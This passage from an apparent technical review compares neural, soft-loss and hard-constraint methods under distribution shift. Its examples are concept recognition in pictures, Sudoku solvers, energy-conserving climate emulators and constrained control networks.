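The accuracy of answers from the exact rule depends on how accurately the model reads the picture. Untuned Qwen read the whole row correctly 97.10% of the time with three binary digits, but only 48.76% of the time with seven. VLC's accuracy fell from 97.37% to 60.31%. Tuning the model to read three-digit rows raised the seven-digit result to 83.77%.

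Some of these answers were right by luck. Two misread binary digits cancel out, so 60.31% of the answers were correct even though only 48.76% of the rows were read correctly. The effect was larger for shapes and colours: with seven objects, Qwen described every object correctly in 62.43% of pictures, but 92.21% of the answers were right. A score for final answers can therefore hide poor recognition here too, even though these networks were not trained through the rule.

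The exact rule gave less of an advantage when the digits looked different. Chen rotated the digits by 10 degrees each, a change that leaves them easy for a person to read. With Qwen, three-digit addition accuracy fell by 16 points for the end-to-end tuned model and by 15 points for VLC with the untuned model. Rotation makes the digits harder for the model to read but doesn't make the addition harder, so a circuit that adds perfectly can't help.

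Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may read pictures far better. Within the Qwen family, going from 3 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of five-object pictures read correctly by 13 to 58 percentage points, depending on the task. But the larger models still scored about 50% on whether the number of ones was odd when they had to answer directly, without a circuit.

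### Unseen combinations of actions

Chen also tested the methods on SDD-OIA with the ordinary rules. The 1,000 out-of-distribution pictures have combinations of safe actions that are absent from the training pictures. The score is exact match, which counts a prediction as correct only if all four actions are right.

VLC with a model tuned on the concept labels did best on both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. The end-to-end tuned model did much worse on unfamiliar scenes than on familiar ones, which suggests that it had learned incomplete or incorrect rules. Prism, in which one model describes the scene and a language model applies the rules, had stable but very low accuracy, at 15.64% on familiar scenes and 17.08% on unfamiliar ones.

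The winning method also made mistakes in most scenes. After tuning, its model identified all 21 concepts correctly in 37.33% of the familiar scenes and 31.92% of the unfamiliar ones. Without tuning, it never identified all 21 correctly. If errors in different concepts were independent, the tuned model's results would correspond to about 95% accuracy per concept in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

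A concept error doesn't always change the action. If a car and a pedestrian both block the road, missing the pedestrian still leads to a stop. With exact rules, the action is correct at least in every scene where the model predicts all the concepts correctly, which here means at least 37.33% and 31.92% of scenes. Any additional correct actions come from scenes where the concept errors don't matter under the current rules, but those errors could matter if the rules changed.

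To separate recognition errors from rule errors, Chen flipped each true concept with a fixed probability before passing the concepts to the circuit. Without flips, every action was right. As the probability rose, the share of correct answers fell, but it never dropped below the share of scenes with every concept correct, which also fell. At a flip rate of 5%, 0.95²¹, or 34%, of scenes would keep all 21 concepts intact, close to the tuned model's result on real renderings. Because the circuit adds no errors of its own, only better recognition can improve the result.

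All of this assumes that the circuit contains the right rules. Chen asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to turn plain-English descriptions of the SDD-OIA rules into formulas. Every formula was usable, but on average they agreed with the correct rules on only 50.7% of possible inputs. This is worse than the wrong formulas on ROAD-R might suggest, because SDD-OIA has far fewer rules than ROAD-R's 243.

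### Slightly noisy pictures

Since exact rules pass on whatever the network outputs, how the network learned its concepts should affect how well the whole system handles a shift. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of obtaining these concepts. In one, a network trains jointly with a fixed program, using only the final answers as labels, much as in DeepProbLog. In the other, a large pretrained model, prompted with a few examples and not trained further, identifies the symbols in the picture and passes them to the same kind of program.

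Adding 3% random noise to the pictures lowered accuracy, though a person could still read them easily. On handwritten arithmetic with three digits and two operators, accuracy fell by 21 points for the jointly trained system and 6 for the prompted one. On identifying plants from their leaves, it fell by 11 and 6 points, respectively. The programs didn't change, so the noise must have affected the symbols.

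A system can lose more accuracy than another and still be the more accurate of the two. Without noise, the best jointly trained system got 96.6% of the arithmetic right, compared with 71.0% for the best prompted model. If the measured losses apply to these two systems, the trained one would still be ahead with noise, at about 76% to 65%. It would also remain well ahead on leaves. On a third task, adding five handwritten digits, the trained system fell below the prompted one when noise was added.

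Stein and colleagues think the trained networks memorise peculiarities of their datasets. For example, one digit looks like a 1 but is labelled 2. The trained network classified it as a 2 and got the sum right, while the prompted model classified it as a 1 and got the sum wrong.

They also checked whether the trained network had identified the true symbols in problems that the jointly trained system solved and the prompted one did not. It had done so in 16% of the leaf problems, 14% of the questions about pictures of objects, and none of the questions about family relationships. The leaf figure is rough because the check relied on ten people, who often disagreed.

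Some of these errors arose because the program was imperfect. In one family puzzle, the prompted model extracted the correct relationships, but the program couldn't deduce the answer from them. The trained network reported a father and son who were not in the text, and this gave the right answer. Joint training can teach a network to misread its input so that a faulty rule produces the expected result. If someone later corrected the rule, the network would still misread the input, and previously correct answers could become wrong.

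## Sudoku puzzles harder than those in training

Errors in the traffic and arithmetic tasks can come from misreading the picture or misapplying the rule, but a Sudoku puzzle with typed digits allows only the second kind. The player completes a partly filled 9-by-9 grid so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Researchers can make the puzzles harder by supplying fewer digits, without changing the rules.

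In the standard version of this test, networks train on 9,000 boards with 31 to 42 given digits. The harder test set has 18,000 boards with 17 to 34, and 17 is the fewest that can give a puzzle a single solution. Fewer given digits tend to mean longer chains of deduction. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) found that its network took more steps on boards from the harder collection that needed more rounds of deduction (a correlation of 0.85). However, *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) found boards from this collection easier to learn than randomly generated puzzles.

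### Why a valid board is a correct one

A proper Sudoku puzzle has exactly one solution, so only the correct board keeps the given digits and follows the rules for rows, columns and boxes. If keeping the given digits counts as a constraint, the violation rate (the share of boards that break at least one constraint) is 100% minus the exact-match rate. A network that solves 90% of boards breaks a constraint on the other 10%, and no method can satisfy the constraints on more boards by giving up accuracy.

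An exact hard layer can't lower accuracy by any measure on a typed Sudoku board, because the rules and the given digits allow only one solution, and the layer returns it even if the network predicts every blank cell wrong. The network's scores therefore don't affect the output, whereas on ROAD-R they select among almost 5 million label sets that obey the rules. This makes the network's accuracy without the layer the more interesting test on Sudoku.

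### Networks that learn the rules from solved boards

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) presents a network layer that learns rules from examples. The layer treats each possible entry, such as "the top-left cell is 5", as a yes-or-no variable and represents it by an arrow of length 1. An entry has probability 1 if its arrow points the same way as a fixed arrow that stands for "true", one half if the two are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Learned weights act as up to 600 logical clauses and determine how the arrows affect one another. The layer keeps the arrows for the given digits still and turns the others, one at a time, to satisfy the clauses as well as possible. Training adjusts the weights to bring the result closer to the solved board.

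SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new boards like those in training, compared with 15.1% for an ordinary convolutional network that was also given the positions of the blank cells. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024) report in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* that SATNet solved 3.2% of the harder boards, so its violation rate rose from 1.7% to 96.8%.

The individual cells on the harder boards must be much harder for SATNet to work out, because having more cells to fill does not explain its lower success rate. The familiar boards have about 45 blanks on average, so solving 98.3% of them corresponds to one wrong cell in about 2,600 if errors are independent. At that rate, SATNet would still solve 97.6% of boards with 64 blanks, the most in the test.

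SATNet probably learned something that works only when many digits are given. *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* (2023) translated a trained SATNet into hundreds of thousands of explicit weighted clauses, whereas Sudoku's ban on repeated digits rules out only 7,290 pairs of entries.

*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) introduced AKOrN, which also has to learn the rules from solved boards. Its units are oscillators, arrows that turn a little at every step. Learned connections pull some oscillators into line with each other and push others apart. The given digits exert a constant pull, while the oscillators in blank cells start in random directions. After a set number of steps, the network reads off a digit for each cell from the resulting pattern.

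AKOrN solved every board similar to those in training. On harder boards, running it for longer than in training raised its accuracy from 17% to 52%. Miyato and colleagues then ran it from 4,096 random starting points per board, with 128 steps each, and kept the result with the lowest energy, a number that falls as the oscillators better fit their connections and the given digits. This raised accuracy to 89.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over five training runs, but took more than half a million steps per puzzle.

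AKOrN did better still when *C-voting* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026) selected the result with the highest average confidence in its digits instead of the lowest energy. With 4,096 starts, AKOrN solved 94.4% of the harder boards. A program that checked each result against the rules would do at least as well as either method, because it would find the correct solution whenever it was among the 4,096 results.

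*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on this test. Its network is a grid of small identical units, one per cell, and each unit takes input only from neighboring cells. The units update at random moments, so repeated runs give different results. One run solved 66.1% of the harder boards, and choosing the most confident of 2,048 runs solved 98.5%. If runs failed independently, five would include a correct solution 99.5% of the time. The remaining 1.5% must therefore be boards on which nearly all runs fail, or on which the network is most confident in a wrong answer.

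These gains came without any change to what the networks had learned, so many of the failures probably happened because the search stopped too early. But some networks had also learned the rules imperfectly. Du and colleagues' own network, IRED, learns to give correct boards low energy. It solved 62.1% of the harder puzzles. In some of its failures, it gave an invalid board a lower energy than the true solution.

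### Rules supplied as a training penalty

A soft loss penalizes rule violations during training using probabilities, but rules about digits apply to definite choices. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 produces definite choices, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, which gives training no gradient to follow. The straight-through estimator computes the penalty from the rounded values but ignores the rounding when it computes slopes. The product loss for a traffic light with red and green both at 0.51 was only 0.26, but with rounding it is 1, so a narrow violation is penalized as much as a blatant one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Transformers as Iterative Solution Improvers for Constraint Satisfaction*, credit Yang, Lee and Park (2022) with applying this method to logical constraints.

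*Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) presents a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, filling in more cells as its predictions for others become more certain. The model can also be trained with penalties for broken rules. It solved all the boards like those in training but only 30.3% of the harder ones in Miyato and colleagues' comparison, and 32.9% in Xu and colleagues'. Neither group reports whether it used the penalties, so these figures don't show whether the penalties help.

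Xu and colleagues' own network, ConsFormer, is trained with a penalty instead of solved boards. For each row, column and box, the penalty adds up how far each digit's count is from 1, then squares the total. A row with two 5s and no 7 is off by one for each of those two digits, so its penalty is 2 squared, or 4. In training, the network starts from a random filling of the blanks and learns to improve it in one step. In use, it repeats this step on a random selection of blanks until the board is valid or it reaches a limit.

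ConsFormer solved 65.88% of the harder boards within 2,000 steps and 77.74% within 10,000. (Xu and colleagues describe the boards by "missing" digits, but the ranges they list are for given digits.) Extra steps don't help every network. The share of boards the recurrent transformer solved fell to 14.0% when it ran for 2,000 steps.

| Network | Source of the rules | Familiar boards solved (%) | Harder boards solved (%) |
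|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | Solved boards | 98.3 | 3.2 |
| Recurrent transformer | Solved boards, perhaps a penalty | 100 | 30.3 to 32.9 |
| IRED | Solved boards | 99.4 | 62.1 |
| ConsFormer, 10,000 steps | Penalty | 100 | 77.7 |
| AKOrN, lowest energy of 4,096 | Solved boards | 100 | 89.5 |
| AKOrN, most confident of 4,096 | Solved boards | – | 94.4 |
| Cellular automaton, most confident of 2,048 | Solved boards | – | 98.5 |

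ConsFormer, which uses a penalty based on the true rules, was no more reliable than the best networks that had to infer them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the networks also differ in design and in how much computation they use per board. ConsFormer does have the practical advantage that users can tell when it has failed, because it checks the rules to decide when to stop.

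### What happens to a misread digit

When the puzzle is given as a picture, a valid board can still be wrong because the network misread a digit, as can happen in NeurASP. According to *NeurASP* (2023), the system's logic program can correct some of these errors by checking either whether the digits as read break a rule or whether they leave the puzzle with no solution. In an example from *Extending Answer Set Programs with Neural Networks* (2020), the network could read a digit as a 1 or a 2, but the same row already has a 1, so the digit must be a 2.

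If the network instead confidently reads a 2 as a 7, the result depends on whether the puzzle needed that digit to have a unique solution. If the other given digits already determine the solution, it has a 2 in that cell, so no board fits the 7. The solver then finds no answer unless it tries less probable readings. If the other digits allow several solutions and one of them has a 7 in that cell, the solver can return that board, which is valid but wrong.

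Fewer given digits therefore make such a system less likely to misread a board, but make an error harder to catch. A network that reads 99.2% of digits correctly reads every given digit correctly on about 75% of boards like those in training, and on about 87% of boards with 17 given digits. Errors on a 17-digit board are harder to catch because 16 digits are never enough to determine a solution. Each of the 17 is therefore necessary, and misreading one will not necessarily cause a contradiction.

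Networks that learn to read digits from pictures as well as solve the puzzle have more ways to fail. On boards given as pictures, SATNet solved 63.2% of the familiar ones but none of the harder ones, while IRED fell from 98.3% to 46.6%. Chang, Flokas and Lipson (2023), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that SATNet solves no picture boards unless its training includes labels for the individual digits. As with the traffic concepts, training on the final answers alone did not teach it which digit each picture showed.

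### The argument for symbolic solvers

Kong and colleagues use these results to argue that neural networks should be combined with symbolic solvers when the rules are strict and known, checking an answer takes little computation, and mistakes have serious consequences. In their proposed system, a network produces an answer and a program checks it. If the answer breaks a rule, the network can try again using the program's list of errors, and if it keeps failing, a conventional solver takes over. No unchecked answer reaches the user, so the system has the same guarantee as an exact hard layer.

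That guarantee is sound, and their best argument for it is that a rule check can show the user whether a particular board is right, which even 99.9% accuracy can't.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. They cite a proof that any network approximating a computable function is wrong on some inputs, and another proof that nearly all predictions from high-dimensional data are extrapolations. The first proof doesn't establish how common the errors are. The second also applies to familiar boards, where AKOrN makes no mistakes, so it can't explain why performance drops on harder ones.

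Some of Kong and colleagues' comparisons also mix different tasks. They report that NeurASP needs only 25 training examples, while the recurrent relational network (RRN), an earlier Sudoku network, needs 216,000 and still fails on harder boards. The 216,000 is the size of RRN's whole dataset, of which 180,000 boards are for training. More importantly, NeurASP was given the rules and learned to read pictures of digits, while RRN learned to solve typed boards. They accept that the tasks differ and say that the point of a solver is to make the learning task easier. That is a reasonable argument for using a solver, but the ratio of 8,640 to 1 doesn't compare two ways of learning the same thing.

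The claim about RRN's failure combines two experiments. RRN's 28.6% on the harder boards comes from Du and colleagues, who trained the models on boards with 31 to 42 given digits, according to their caption. The 180,000 boards in RRN's own training set have 17 to 34 given digits, so the "harder" boards resemble that training data. The result therefore doesn't show that RRN fails this test after training on those 180,000 boards.

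NeurASP's zero violations aren't comparable with the other networks' scores either. Every wrong answer from AKOrN on typed boards counts as a violation, but a wrong answer caused by a misread digit does not.

For typed Sudoku, a specialised solver alone would be hundreds to thousands of times faster than a single run of a network, based on Kong and colleagues' own figures. A run takes about 10 milliseconds, and AKOrN uses 4,096 of them, while the solver Tdoku takes about 2.7 microseconds per puzzle and 42 microseconds on the hardest. Kong and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as the fast route, with the solver needed only for the 10.5% of boards that AKOrN gets wrong. A network is more useful when the input is a picture or when exact search is slow, as it can be on larger Sudoku boards. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) took its 25-by-25 boards from a collection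 in which the general-purpose solver Z3 had solved only 42 of 100 puzzles.

### Under 1% without symbolic help

Kong and colleagues say that a purely neural system with a violation rate below 1% on a preregistered out-of-distribution benchmark would prove them wrong. The system may not call a solver or a rule checker, and its design may not enforce the rules. ConsFormer, which they count among the neural solvers, wouldn't qualify because it checks the board to decide when to stop.

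AKOrN reportedly levels off at a violation rate of about 10.5% even with maximum computation. Confidence voting has since reduced that to 5.6%, and Etcheverry and colleagues' network reaches 1.5%, which is close to the criterion but misses it. Their network also holds the given digits fixed by design, which could count as enforcing part of the task.

Another recent network, PTRM, solves 98.8% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very difficult puzzles. That would also fall just short, and it doesn't test distribution shift, because PTRM trained on puzzles from the same collection. As evidence on language models, Kong and colleagues give GPT-5's score of 33% on a set of creative Sudoku variants, but GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.

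The most serious challenge comes from *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), whose network counts how often entries occur together and treats pairs that never do as forbidden. From ordinary Sudoku, it learned all 7,290 forbidden pairs, plus three false ones that arose by chance. It then combined these with prohibitions learned separately from grids whose only rule was that neither main diagonal may repeat a digit. With both sets, it solved all 200 puzzles it was given in X-Sudoku, which has both kinds of rule, without having trained on any X-Sudoku puzzles. It solved none with the ordinary prohibitions alone.

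Zero failures in 200 puzzles is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.5%, so showing that the rate is below 1% would require a larger test. The benchmark would also have to be preregistered. It is also debatable whether the network qualifies, because it settles only when its board breaks none of the rules it has learned. This resembles a built-in rule checker, although the network found the rules itself.

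Meeting the criterion would refute the claim that neural solvers always keep breaking rules under shift. Their answers would still be worth checking, because a network with a violation rate of 0.5% would return an invalid board about once in 200 puzzles, and a check that takes less than a microsecond would catch it.

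## Numerical constraints in a warmer climate and outside the training range

Scientists and engineers also constrain networks with equations and inequalities, such as conservation of energy. These rules apply to numbers rather than yes-or-no labels, so findings about them may not apply to clauses like "not red or not green". But studies of climate models and control systems have compared a plain network, a soft loss and a hard layer on the same shifted data, which studies of driving and language rarely did.

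### Networks that must conserve energy

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into columns tens of kilometres wide, which is too coarse to show individual clouds. A network can learn how clouds affect each column from a finer, slower simulation. Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, trained such networks on a simulated planet covered by ocean. Each network takes 304 numbers describing a column, such as its temperature and humidity at different heights, and predicts 218 numbers, including rainfall and the heating rate at each height. The predictions must satisfy four linear equations for the conservation of energy, water, sunlight and heat radiation. The warming effect of carbon dioxide is only about 1 watt per square metre, so even a small artificial source of energy could hide it.

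The soft loss is α times the mean squared imbalance in the four equations, plus (1 − α) times the ordinary squared error. The hard version predicts only 214 of the outputs and calculates the other four from the equations.

A fuller study, *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021), describes the calculation. The first step uses the rule that the sunlight entering a column equals the sunlight absorbed by the air plus the sunlight absorbed by the surface. If the network predicts 340 watts per square metre entering and 80 absorbed by the air, the layer sets the surface value to 260. It then calculates the heat radiation at the surface, next the moistening of the lowest layer of air, and finally the heating of that air, which depends on the three earlier values.

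If the air really absorbs 70, the surface value should be 270. The layer's output still obeys the equation because the −10 error at the surface cancels the +10 error in the air. In the fuller study, the calculated outputs tended to have larger errors than the others. Training through the layer made them more accurate in nine of ten comparisons than having a program add them after training, although the overall error differed by no more than 3%.

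### Four degrees of warming

Beucler, Rasp and colleagues tested the networks in the training climate and in one whose sea surface was 4°C warmer everywhere. A network that doesn't enforce an equation will almost never satisfy it exactly, so the violation rate would be close to 100% for every network except the one with hard constraints. The table therefore reports violation as the mean squared imbalance. Both measures are in (W/m²)².

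| Network | Error, training climate | Error, warmer climate | Violation, training climate | Violation, warmer climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 295 | 747 | 28 | 265 |
| No constraints | 156 | 633 | 458 | 300,000 |
| Soft loss, α = 0.01 | 154 | 471 | 125 | 2,000 |
| Soft loss, α = 0.5 | 177 | 496 | 5 | 470 |
| Hard layer | 169 | 567 | 0 (to rounding) | 0 (to rounding) |

Warming increased the plain network's violation about 650-fold. The square root of the figure in the table gives the typical imbalance, which rose from 21 to about 550 watts per square metre. Violations varied widely between columns, so a minority of columns probably account for most of the increase.

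With α = 0.5, the soft loss reduced violation of the equations by about 99% relative to the plain network in both climates. But the remaining violation was 94 times as large in the warmer climate as in the training climate, which made it about as large as the plain network's violation in the training climate.

Exact conservation reduced the error after warming by only about 10% compared with the plain network, while the lighter soft loss reduced it by 26%. The hard layer may have done worse because its calculated outputs accumulate the errors of all the other terms in their equations, which grow with warming. However, the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs, so the ranking of the constrained networks could be partly due to chance.

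Beucler and colleagues concluded from these results that constraints help a network generalise. But in a later paper by the same group, *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2020), all three kinds of network failed in the Tropics of the warmer planet, where temperatures are higher than any in the training data. Their errors there included a fivefold overestimate of how much convection moistens the air. The planet-wide averages look better, probably because warmed columns far from the equator still resemble training columns closer to it. The four constraint equations leave 214 of the 218 outputs free, so a network can conserve energy exactly and still put the heat at the wrong height.

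In the training climate, the hard layer reduces accuracy only slightly. Its error was 8% above the plain network's with three months of training data, and 2% above it in the fuller study, which used a year of data. A heavy penalty reduces accuracy much more. At α = 0.99, the error was higher than linear regression's, and the equations still didn't balance. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) found the same trade-off in a model of distillation, where a heavier penalty lowered violations and raised error.

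Changing the inputs helped more than constraining the outputs. The amount of water vapour that air can hold rises roughly exponentially with temperature, so a warmer climate produces humidity values absent from the network's training data. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of that maximum, changes much less. In the 2020 paper, using relative humidity instead significantly improved predictions on the warmer planet. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) transformed three inputs in a similar way, then trained a network on a cold planet and tested it on a warm one. The network's error was within about 25% of the error of one trained on the warm planet. Lane coordinates helped trajectory predictors on bent roads for the same reason, because they made new inputs resemble the training data.

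*Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* (2024) found that, for networks running inside a full climate model, design choices such as using relative humidity helped in an unseen climate but could not replace training on several climates.

### Inequalities outside the training range

An inequality leaves more freedom than an equation, so a layer needs to act only when the output is on the wrong side. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give a formula for this. Let y be the network's list of outputs, and let the rule be a·y ≤ b, where a and b can depend on the input. The layer returns

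y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖².

In their example, the first output must be at least x times the second, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. At x = 1, the network returns (3, 5). Then a·y = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4), the nearest allowed point.

A similar formula handles several inequalities at once. It moves the output parallel to the boundary of every rule that already holds, so repairing one rule can't break another. CASPER's repairs could break other rules when it corrected Sudoku rows and columns in separate groups. The formula works only if the rules are independent of one another, which limits how many it can handle. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a layer that accepts any number of rules.

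Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a curve with one input and one output. The input ran from −2 to 2, and each of four stretches had its own upper or lower limit on the output. They trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them on the whole range. In a second experiment, the training points covered the whole range. Violation here is the average distance by which the output passes its limit.

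| Network | Error, trained on part of the range | Violation, trained on part of the range | Error, trained on the whole range | Violation, trained on the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 1.85 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Soft loss | 2.36 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

When training points covered the whole range, the three networks were about equally accurate. Outside the training range, the network trained with the soft loss did worse than the plain network on both measures, while HardNet's error was less than a tenth of the plain network's.

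The comparison puts the soft loss at a disadvantage because it penalised violations only at the 50 training points. Checking a limit doesn't require a label, so the penalty could also have covered inputs between 1.2 and 2.

HardNet's advantage also depends on how informative these limits are. At an input of 2, for example, the true value is −2 and the rule requires an output of at most −1.5. A function that was perfect inside the training range and returned the limit everywhere outside it would have an error of 0.16, the same as HardNet's. The rules alone can therefore account for the whole improvement. Conservation of energy constrains any single output much less, which would help explain why enforcing it exactly made so little difference in the warmer climate.

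Min and Azizan also prove a guarantee about accuracy. Suppose the true output obeys the rules and the allowed outputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two allowed outputs is also allowed. Then moving to the nearest allowed output never increases the distance from the truth. This is true for every input, so it survives any shift that leaves the rules true. (HardNet's formula for several inequalities doesn't always pick the nearest point, so there it can increase the error, but only by a limited factor.)

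The guarantee doesn't extend to labels. Suppose a layer enforces "not red or not green" by requiring the two scores to sum to at most 1. It changes scores of 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green to 0.55 and 0.45. If the light is green, the squared distance from the truth falls from 0.65 to 0.605, as the theorem guarantees. But at a threshold of 0.5, the prediction changes from "red and green" to "red", and the number of wrong labels rises from one to two.

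### Violations close to the data

A soft loss can appear to work because the test data don't include the inputs where it fails. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, measured such failures by searching near each example for an input that makes the network break a rule. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and let the search change each one by up to 0.1. Their adversity index is the share of examples with a violation nearby.

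DeepSaDe is a training method that builds the guarantee into the network's weights. Gradient descent adjusts the earlier layers, while a solver chooses weights for the last layer that satisfy the rule for every input within a given range. The program calculates what values the last layer can receive by passing the input ranges through the earlier layers. For example, if a and b lie between 0 and 1, 2a − b lies between −1 and 2. Input features that appear in the rule go straight to the last layer.

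Goyal and colleagues calculated the index for three of their five tasks. In the first, a household's predicted expenses must not exceed its income, and those for going out must be less than 5% of its income. In the second, a loan applicant with a low salary and no credit history must be refused. In the third, a Beatles song must be classified as rock or pop. The soft loss for the loan and song tasks is the semantic loss.

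| Task | Method | Test predictions that obey the rule (%) | Adversity index (%) | Task accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | Soft loss | 93.5 | 97 | error 30.5 | 4 minutes |
| | DeepSaDe | 100 | 0 | error 38.4 | 28 hours |
| Loans | Soft loss | 100 | 0.2 | 80.2% | 45 seconds |
| | DeepSaDe | 100 | 0 | 80.0% | 7 minutes |
| Songs | Soft loss | 99.97 | 42 | 82.5% | 2 minutes |
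| | DeepSaDe | 100 | 0 | 80.1% | 2 hours |

On the songs, the network trained with the soft loss would show almost no violations on a test set, yet 42% of the examples had a violation nearby. The adversity index is also the highest violation rate that any shift could cause by moving each example no further than 0.1 in any feature. An ordinary shift would usually cause fewer violations, because the search can pick combinations of features that no real household or song has.

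DeepSaDe's guarantee covers only a limited range of inputs, normally from the lowest to the highest value of each feature in the training data. It doesn't cover a household with a higher income than any in training, whereas a hard layer would still correct the prediction for that household. Providing the guarantee can also greatly reduce accuracy. When networks had to read four handwritten digits whose sum exceeded 10, DeepSaDe got all four right 6.6% of the time, compared with 23.9% for a plain network.

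A test can miss violations of even a very simple rule. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* trained networks to fit a curve that had to rise everywhere, with a penalty for violations at 200 points. Only 2 of 100 training runs had no violations on a grid of 10,000 points. The average run broke the rule at 0.6% of points, and at that rate a test of 100 random points would find no violations more than half the time. With more inputs, the same number of points covers the space more thinly. Another soft method proposed in the paper passed all 100 runs for the curve but failed every run on a related task with four or five inputs.

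### Hard layers that need many steps

The most direct recent comparison of soft and hard methods under shift comes from control engineering. In *LMI-Net*, Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2026) gave networks the equations of a system under random pushes and required them to return an ellipse that the system's state would never leave. An ellipse is safe if a certain matrix calculated from it has no positive eigenvalue, which a program can check.

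No simple formula gives the nearest allowed output here, so the layer alternates between two easier corrections. One restores the equations that link the matrix to the ellipse, and the other sets eigenvalues of the wrong sign to zero. Tang and colleagues prove that repeating these corrections converges to an allowed output whenever one exists. They trained the hard network with 500 steps, then varied the number of steps when using it. The table gives violation rates in percent.

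| Method | Training distribution | Slower systems | Larger pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft loss | 12.0 | 94.4 | 77.7 |
| Hard layer, 500 steps | 12.9 | 2.8 | 26.0 |
| Hard layer, 2,000 steps | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Hard layer, 4,000 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On familiar systems, the soft loss was as reliable as the hard layer with 500 steps, but after either shift the soft loss failed on most systems. The hard layer's violations also rose with larger pushes, because it needed more steps to converge. An engineer who chose the number of steps from familiar data alone would have stopped at 2,000 and missed this increase.

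In a harder task, the network also had to design a controller that keeps the system stable. The soft network's controllers left 57% of unfamiliar systems unstable, compared with 3% in training. The hard layer left none unstable from 1,000 steps onwards, but 3.4% of its outputs broke the matrix rule even after 4,000 steps. A conventional solver never broke the rule and took only about twice as long. Tang and colleagues don't report the size of the ellipses, which the networks were meant to minimize, so it is unclear how much accuracy the layer sacrifices.

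### Which findings carry over to logical clauses

The weakness of soft losses under shift should carry over to logical constraints, because a penalty acts only on training inputs, whatever rule it encodes. The size of the effect may differ, since an energy imbalance can keep growing as inputs become more extreme, while a logical clause is either kept or broken. The soft loss against duplicate roles still worked well when the text changed from newspapers to fiction, so a collapse like the one in the control task isn't inevitable.

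The results on hidden violations apply most directly to logical constraints, because the rules about loans and songs are already logical clauses with conditions on the input, and the classifiers choose between discrete answers. The same kind of search could test any network with numerical inputs, but it is much harder for large networks that take in video.

Calculating some outputs from the others requires equations. An equation with one unknown usually has one solution, but "not red or not green" determines green only when red is on. A logical layer therefore often has to select one of several possible repairs and can select the wrong one, an error that can't occur when an output is calculated by subtraction.

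Stopping early also affects numerical and logical constraints differently. For curved numerical constraints, Goertzen and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the violation shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. An engineer can allow for a small remaining violation by making the rule slightly stricter than necessary. A logical solver that runs out of time may have no valid answer to return, and a clause is either satisfied or not, so it can't be made slightly stricter to compensate.
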